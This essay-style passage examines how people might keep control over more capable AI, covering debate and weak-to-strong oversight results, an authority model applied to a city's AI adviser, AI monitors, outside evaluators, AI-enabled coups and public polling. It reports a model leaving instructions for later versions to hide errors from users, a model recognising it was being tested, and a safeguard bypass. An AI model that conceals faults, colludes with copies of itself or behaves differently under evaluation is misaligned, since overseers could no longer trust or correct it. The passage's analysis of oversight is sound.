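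One possible solution is to let AI help a weaker judge. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code, and it found substantially more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model improved on its results, finding about as many bugs as it found alone with fewer false reports.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in the same year. Two AI models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judge had to choose without seeing the story. People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had to guess. The result is encouraging because the judges knew much less than the debaters. But the judges lacked only information, and the debaters could quote passages that any adult would understand. A superintelligence might rely on a step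 that no quotation could make clear to its judge.

In a 2025 study, Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure what happens to oversight as the gap in ability grows. They had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games, and rated the models much as chess players are rated. They then calculated how often a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, would succeed if the strongest model was rated 400 points above the first. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points for every one their opponent gets.

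Weaker models overseeing a stronger one succeeded 52% of the time in debate, but about 14% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10% when the stronger model tried to hide a flaw in code, and 9% in a war game. These figures come from models playing simplified games, and people with better tools might do better or worse. Success rates also fall as the strongest model improves. A weaker overseer is therefore most likely to succeed if people can turn the dispute into something it can judge before the gap between it and the stronger model grows much larger.

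## What could human leaders still do, and which people would lead?

Most leaders already oversee people who know more than they do. A health minister usually can't perform surgery, company directors seldom understand their engineers' work in detail, and a judge may have to weigh the testimony of two chemists who disagree.

Leaders can test expert advice without redoing the work behind it. Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1993, US federal judges have screened scientific evidence by asking, for example, whether anyone has tested a method and how often it gives wrong answers. Judges can ask these questions without scientific training. Courts can also punish leaders who don't ask questions. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement or finding out how the chief executive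 had arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court later found them grossly negligent.

Leaders can also have experts argue against each other. President Kennedy approved the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. During the missile crisis the next year, he had his advisers argue for different responses and sometimes left the room so they would speak freely. A leader could do the same with several AI advisers, provided they didn't all have the same blind spots.

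### The right to decide and the power to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective influence over what happens. *Types of Handoff to AIs* illustrates the difference with a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to manage his kingdom. The king's word is law, but the vizier's intentions are a better guide to whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

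In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent makes proposals. The principal's effort, *E*, is also her chance of learning enough to choose the best option herself. Otherwise, she accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. The agent has a proposal with probability *e*, which we can call its competence. The probability that this proposal is also what she would have wanted is *α*, the agreement between their interests. If neither finds an option, nothing happens.

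Let a good decision be worth 1, anything else 0, and the cost of checking *E*²/2. The principal can then expect

*E* + (1 − *E*)*αe* − *E*²/2.

A little more effort gains her 1 − *αe* and costs her *E*, so she does best by setting

*E* = 1 − *αe*.

To apply this to AI, imagine that the mayor of Ana's city has an AI adviser whose interests agree with the mayor's 90% of the time. The numbers are only an illustration. If the adviser's competence is 0.5, the mayor's best effort is 0.55. If a new version raises the adviser's competence to 0.95, her best effort falls to about 0.15.

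The mayor gains by the model's measure, since her expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.87. But the AI's proposals now settle 81% of decisions, up from 22.5%, and the share in which the AI gets something she wouldn't have wanted rises from about 2% to 8%. This happens because reading the files is no longer worth her time, even though nobody has deceived her or taken away her right to decide.

Two of the model's assumptions favour the new adviser. The first is that the mayor knows how far the adviser agrees with her. If the agreement is 0.5 and she still believes it is 0.9, she will get 0.54 instead of the 0.87 she expects. The second is that an unwanted decision is no worse than doing nothing. If each unwanted decision took 5 off her total, the best level of effort for her with the better adviser would rise from 0.15 to 0.62. She should therefore check little of the AI's routine work and much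 more of anything that could ruin the city.

Aghion and Tirole also explain that a boss might give up the formal right to decide because people work harder on proposals when they don't expect to be overruled. As far as anyone knows, an AI doesn't need this encouragement, so the mayor has less reason to give up the right. The difficulty is keeping that right from becoming as empty as the child king's.

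### Setting aims and settling conflicts of value

The most natural role for human leaders is to set the aims and let AI find the means. The public would then keep the power over common purposes that Pettit and Ball want it to have. The council could tell its AI to run the buses so that everyone over 70 can reach the clinic within 40 minutes.

Any instruction leaves gaps for the AI to fill, though, and the council sees only the plans the AI brings it. In the 1970s, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how much power this gives to whoever makes the proposals. Suppose the council would ideally spend $10 million on buses, but last year's budget of $4 million stays in force if it rejects the AI's plan. If it dislikes overspending and underspending equally, it will accept any plan up to almost $16 million, because $16 million is as far from its ideal as $4 million is. An AI that favoured buses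 could therefore get almost $6 million more than the council thinks right. The council can protect itself by asking for rival plans and by making sure that the outcome of rejecting a plan is acceptable.

People could also keep settling conflicts of value, such as whether commuters or clinic patients should get the better service. They can do this without knowing more than the machine, but their choices can depend on how the options are described. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, 22% did. An AI that wrote every briefing could settle many such conflicts by its choice of words, perhaps without anyone intending it.

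Competition pushes leaders towards vague aims. A company that debates its purpose every quarter may lose business to one whose AI changes strategy every day. The easiest way to keep up is to give the AI an aim like "grow", which rules out almost nothing.

### Reserving decisions and taking power back

Leaders can list the decisions that no machine may make. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A list like this focuses human attention on the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

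Leaders can keep the formal right to make a decision and still lose control over it. Under the US Constitution, only Congress can declare war, and it last did so in 1942, yet American troops have since fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Congress authorised some of these wars by resolution, but it never voted on whether to fight in Korea. Similarly, a city might reserve the decision to close a hospital, but if its AI had sensibly moved the surgeons to other sites and sent new patients elsewhere, the hospital would be nearly empty before anyone voted on closing it.

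Time limits on delegated power offer a different protection. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and for centuries they stepped down, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Modern time limits tend to fail less dramatically. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire after four years. The deadline forced Congress to discuss the powers again, but Congress then made 14 of them permanent.

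Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes how people could defer fully to AI on some tasks while keeping control of others. Ana's council could hand over bus timetables for three years but keep the budget. But it can end the arrangement only if someone else can still write a timetable. Planners kept on for that purpose cost money and seem to do nothing, so a bus company that sacked them would have lower costs than one that didn't. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring every operator to keep a working fallback, much as they require banks to hold capital.

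### AI that checks AI

Boaz Barak proposes that aligned AIs monitor other AIs. People would then need monitors they could trust and the ability to act when one raised an alarm, but they wouldn't have to understand everything a more capable system did.

Some AI companies expect to need something similar. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* says they have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led an OpenAI team on the problem, wrote that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Leike, now at Anthropic, hopes for an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it. He thinks this would be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly.

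A second AI checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two AIs each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past. Copies of one model could easily miss most of the same faults, or even cooperate. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, had left instructions for later versions of itself to conceal errors and unwanted behaviour from users. It is encouraging that OpenAI noticed, but a later version used as a checker might have received the same instructions.

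Monitoring may also become harder. Developers now read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman says this written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

Competition is another difficulty, because companies can't use computing power spent on watchers to train the next model. That is one reason Barak's approach needs a cap on the rate of progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman have since called on AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. This would supply a cap if the companies could agree on how to measure "smart" and each could tell when another had exceeded the limit.

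### Knowing how much is already automated

In its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research planned to give significant attention for the rest of the year to automated AI research and the handover of decisions to AI that comes with it. It wants reports from AI companies that would show governments how far that handover has gone.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a plan for using such reports. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that government and the public be able to see how far automation has gone, and that officials decide in advance what level is likely to bring severe risks. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing development would do more good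 than harm, so they favour preparations they would have little reason to regret if the danger never came.

Information of this kind can change minds quickly. Zvi wrote in *AI #194* that many people who follow the field changed their forecasts substantially after METR published an assessment of how fast AI was accelerating research in November 2026. He thought people had updated too much, though part of the change was people catching up.

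A report could also be accurate but misleading about who makes the decisions. It might truthfully state that a researcher approved every experiment, when an AI proposed them all and the researcher accepted each one in a few seconds. To measure human authority, companies would have to record how often people reject or change the AI's proposals and how long they spend deciding. A low rejection rate could mean that the proposals were excellent or that people weren't checking them, so inspectors would need to plant some bad proposals and see whether people reject them.

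### Outsiders inside the companies

Amodei's plan for pacing AI development starts with outside evaluators. Apollo Research argues that these evaluators need the same access as employees, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before there was a finished model to test.

Apollo will try this at OpenAI. Six of its people will spend four months looking for signs that models sabotage safeguards, resist instructions or hide such behaviour during tests. The Geek reports that they will see some of the source code and training data, along with test results and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material for security, engineering or intellectual property reasons, which gives it a large say in what Apollo can find out. It may also remove confidential details and some of the evidence from Apollo's two public reports, but it can't suppress a conclusion for being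 unfavourable.

Evaluators also have little power over what a company does after they test its model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a method that reliably got round GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before its release. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers of a later model, Astra, told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. About half the time, Astra had recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was hard to interpret.

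Rodriguez adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable requirements. An evaluator can hardly enforce a standard that depends on what a rival does. Financial auditors have more influence because a company whose auditor won't sign its accounts may be delisted from the stock exchange. If every AI company needed an evaluator's signature before a release, a company that held back a system would be at less of a disadvantage.

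### Could any of this last?

Zvi doubts that any known arrangement for keeping people in charge of a superintelligence would be stable. The arrangements above are good reason for this doubt, because each requires giving something up, and the gain from dropping it grows as AI improves. He quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and has watched organisations, whatever their original goal, converge on bringing AI about faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

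Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that control can keep pace with AI if people invest in it. They want more research on controlling agents, better tools for applying what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They would also make companies liable for what their agents do, so that dropping a safeguard could cost more than it saved. OpenAI has shown that a company can shift its priorities after a shock. Business Today reports that, according to Brockman, it paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to move engineers to security. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument answers Zvi fairly well for the agents of 2026, but much less well for a system that could defeat any control people know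 how to build.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AIs might slow progress down soon after people put them in charge. They might fear its pace as much as people do, and they would probably be better at negotiating and at building the technology that rivals need to coordinate. But people wouldn't have to give up control to benefit from those skills. Two companies could ask AI to design a slowdown that each could verify, and then decide for themselves whether to accept it.

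Requiring an arrangement to be permanent from the start is also too demanding. If human control has a 2% chance each year of failing for good, it has only about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and will almost certainly fail eventually. But if people learn from near misses and halve the annual risk every ten years, the chance that control never fails is about 67%. Zvi is therefore right about any arrangement whose risks stay constant. Whether he is right in general depends on whether people improve their controls faster than AI outgrows them, and there is no good evidence yet that they can.

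### Control by a few

Even if people stay in charge, power might rest with only a handful of them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AIs that are personally loyal to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the government or army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover, hack its opponents or develop weapons.

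Coups have often failed because people refused to take part. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball quotes David Hume's remark that rulers have "nothing to support them" but opinion. An army of obedient machines would give rulers support that doesn't depend on opinion.

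This makes obedience in AI dangerous as well as useful. An AI that always accepts correction from people is safer than one that doesn't, but an AI that obeys one person in everything gives that person the power of an army. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and want independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties. Refusing is much less risky than intervening to rescue democracy, as Scott Alexander's robot soldiers would, because an AI that only refuses doesn't have to judge when a rescue is needed and leaves people to settle the conflict.

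Some proposals for keeping AI under control would also leave fewer people in charge of it. The Harvard Salient complains that Ball's remedies would restrict knowledge about advanced AI to a trusted few and give a handful of companies, presumably including his employer, a monopoly. In Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks why a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should define safety standards for the whole world. In the same article, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that companies asking for government intervention want protection from competition.

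Their suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere. Having fewer developers can make the race less reckless, as the simple race model predicts, but it also leaves fewer people to stop a developer who abuses his position. A country can reduce this conflict by limiting who may build the most powerful systems without limiting who may inspect and use them. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing access among several bodies, so that a court or a legislature could use AI as capable as the president's. But wider access gives thieves and spies more places to attack, so it would need good security.

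### Who was asked?

Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* (2026) notes that no country held a referendum before companies put AI into billions of lives. It quotes Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, who says that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion. Governments and universities do little to counterbalance companies in developing the most advanced AI. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

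AI, like electricity, is being introduced without a referendum. But the people selling electricity didn't think it might kill everyone, whereas Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. People may accept a risk like that for themselves, as mountaineers do, but they have no right to accept it for everyone else.

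Companies have asked the public about smaller questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project consulted roughly 1,000 Americans on a chatbot's rules. The participants contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organisers kept the statements that were popular across groups with different opinions, and the resulting list overlapped by roughly half with the rules Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at language and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers, then changed some of the rules that conflicted with their judgments.

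These experiments show that ordinary people can write workable rules for a model, but the companies chose what to ask them. Obsolete asks Amodei whether any public would vote to allow recursive self-improvement if given the choice in a citizens' assembly or a referendum.

Ireland used a citizens' assembly and a referendum to decide whether to keep its constitutional ban on abortion. From 2016, the assembly's 99 citizens had time to learn about the issue from experts and campaigners, and they recommended changing the ban. The government then put the final decision to the whole country in a 2018 referendum, and 66% voted for repeal. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) suggests that AI could help many more people take part in such consultations by gathering and summarising their views. Citizens would then need some way to check that the summaries were fair.

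### What Americans want

Without a vote, polls are the best evidence of what people want, though their results depend a good deal on how the questions are worded. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026.

| Pollster and dates | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |
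| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should US companies stop or slow down building powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
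| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |

YouGov conducted two of these polls about two weeks apart. In one, 71% said AI was advancing too quickly, but in the other only 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop. One poll covered registered voters and the other all adults, but some people probably dislike the pace without wanting companies to change it. When Quinnipiac's question gave a reason and an end point, 77% supported slowing or stopping. People seem more willing to support a pause that lasts until someone has checked that AI is safe than one with no stated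 purpose.

The parties differ less than politicians' speeches suggest. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 59% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. Of the four pollsters that published results by party, only CBS News found that a minority of Republicans, 41%, favored caution.

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey that asked about 2,000 American adults about the hopeful futures AI companies describe. Of those surveyed, 68% wanted people to make all major decisions, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. At least 14% therefore objected to living under superintelligence without objecting to its existence. The survey also found that 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing, but the button was hypothetical, and a real halt might deprive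 them of a medicine or a job.

American voters have formal authority over AI through Congress, but so far little real authority. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 midterms, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a veto from a president who opposes binding rules would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin expects more progress from measures that both parties already like, and from attaching AI rules to bills that Congress must pass anyway.

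Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. Everyone else has to rely on their own governments. Kenya's parliament, for example, can regulate the AI that companies sell in Kenya but not the AI they train in Texas.
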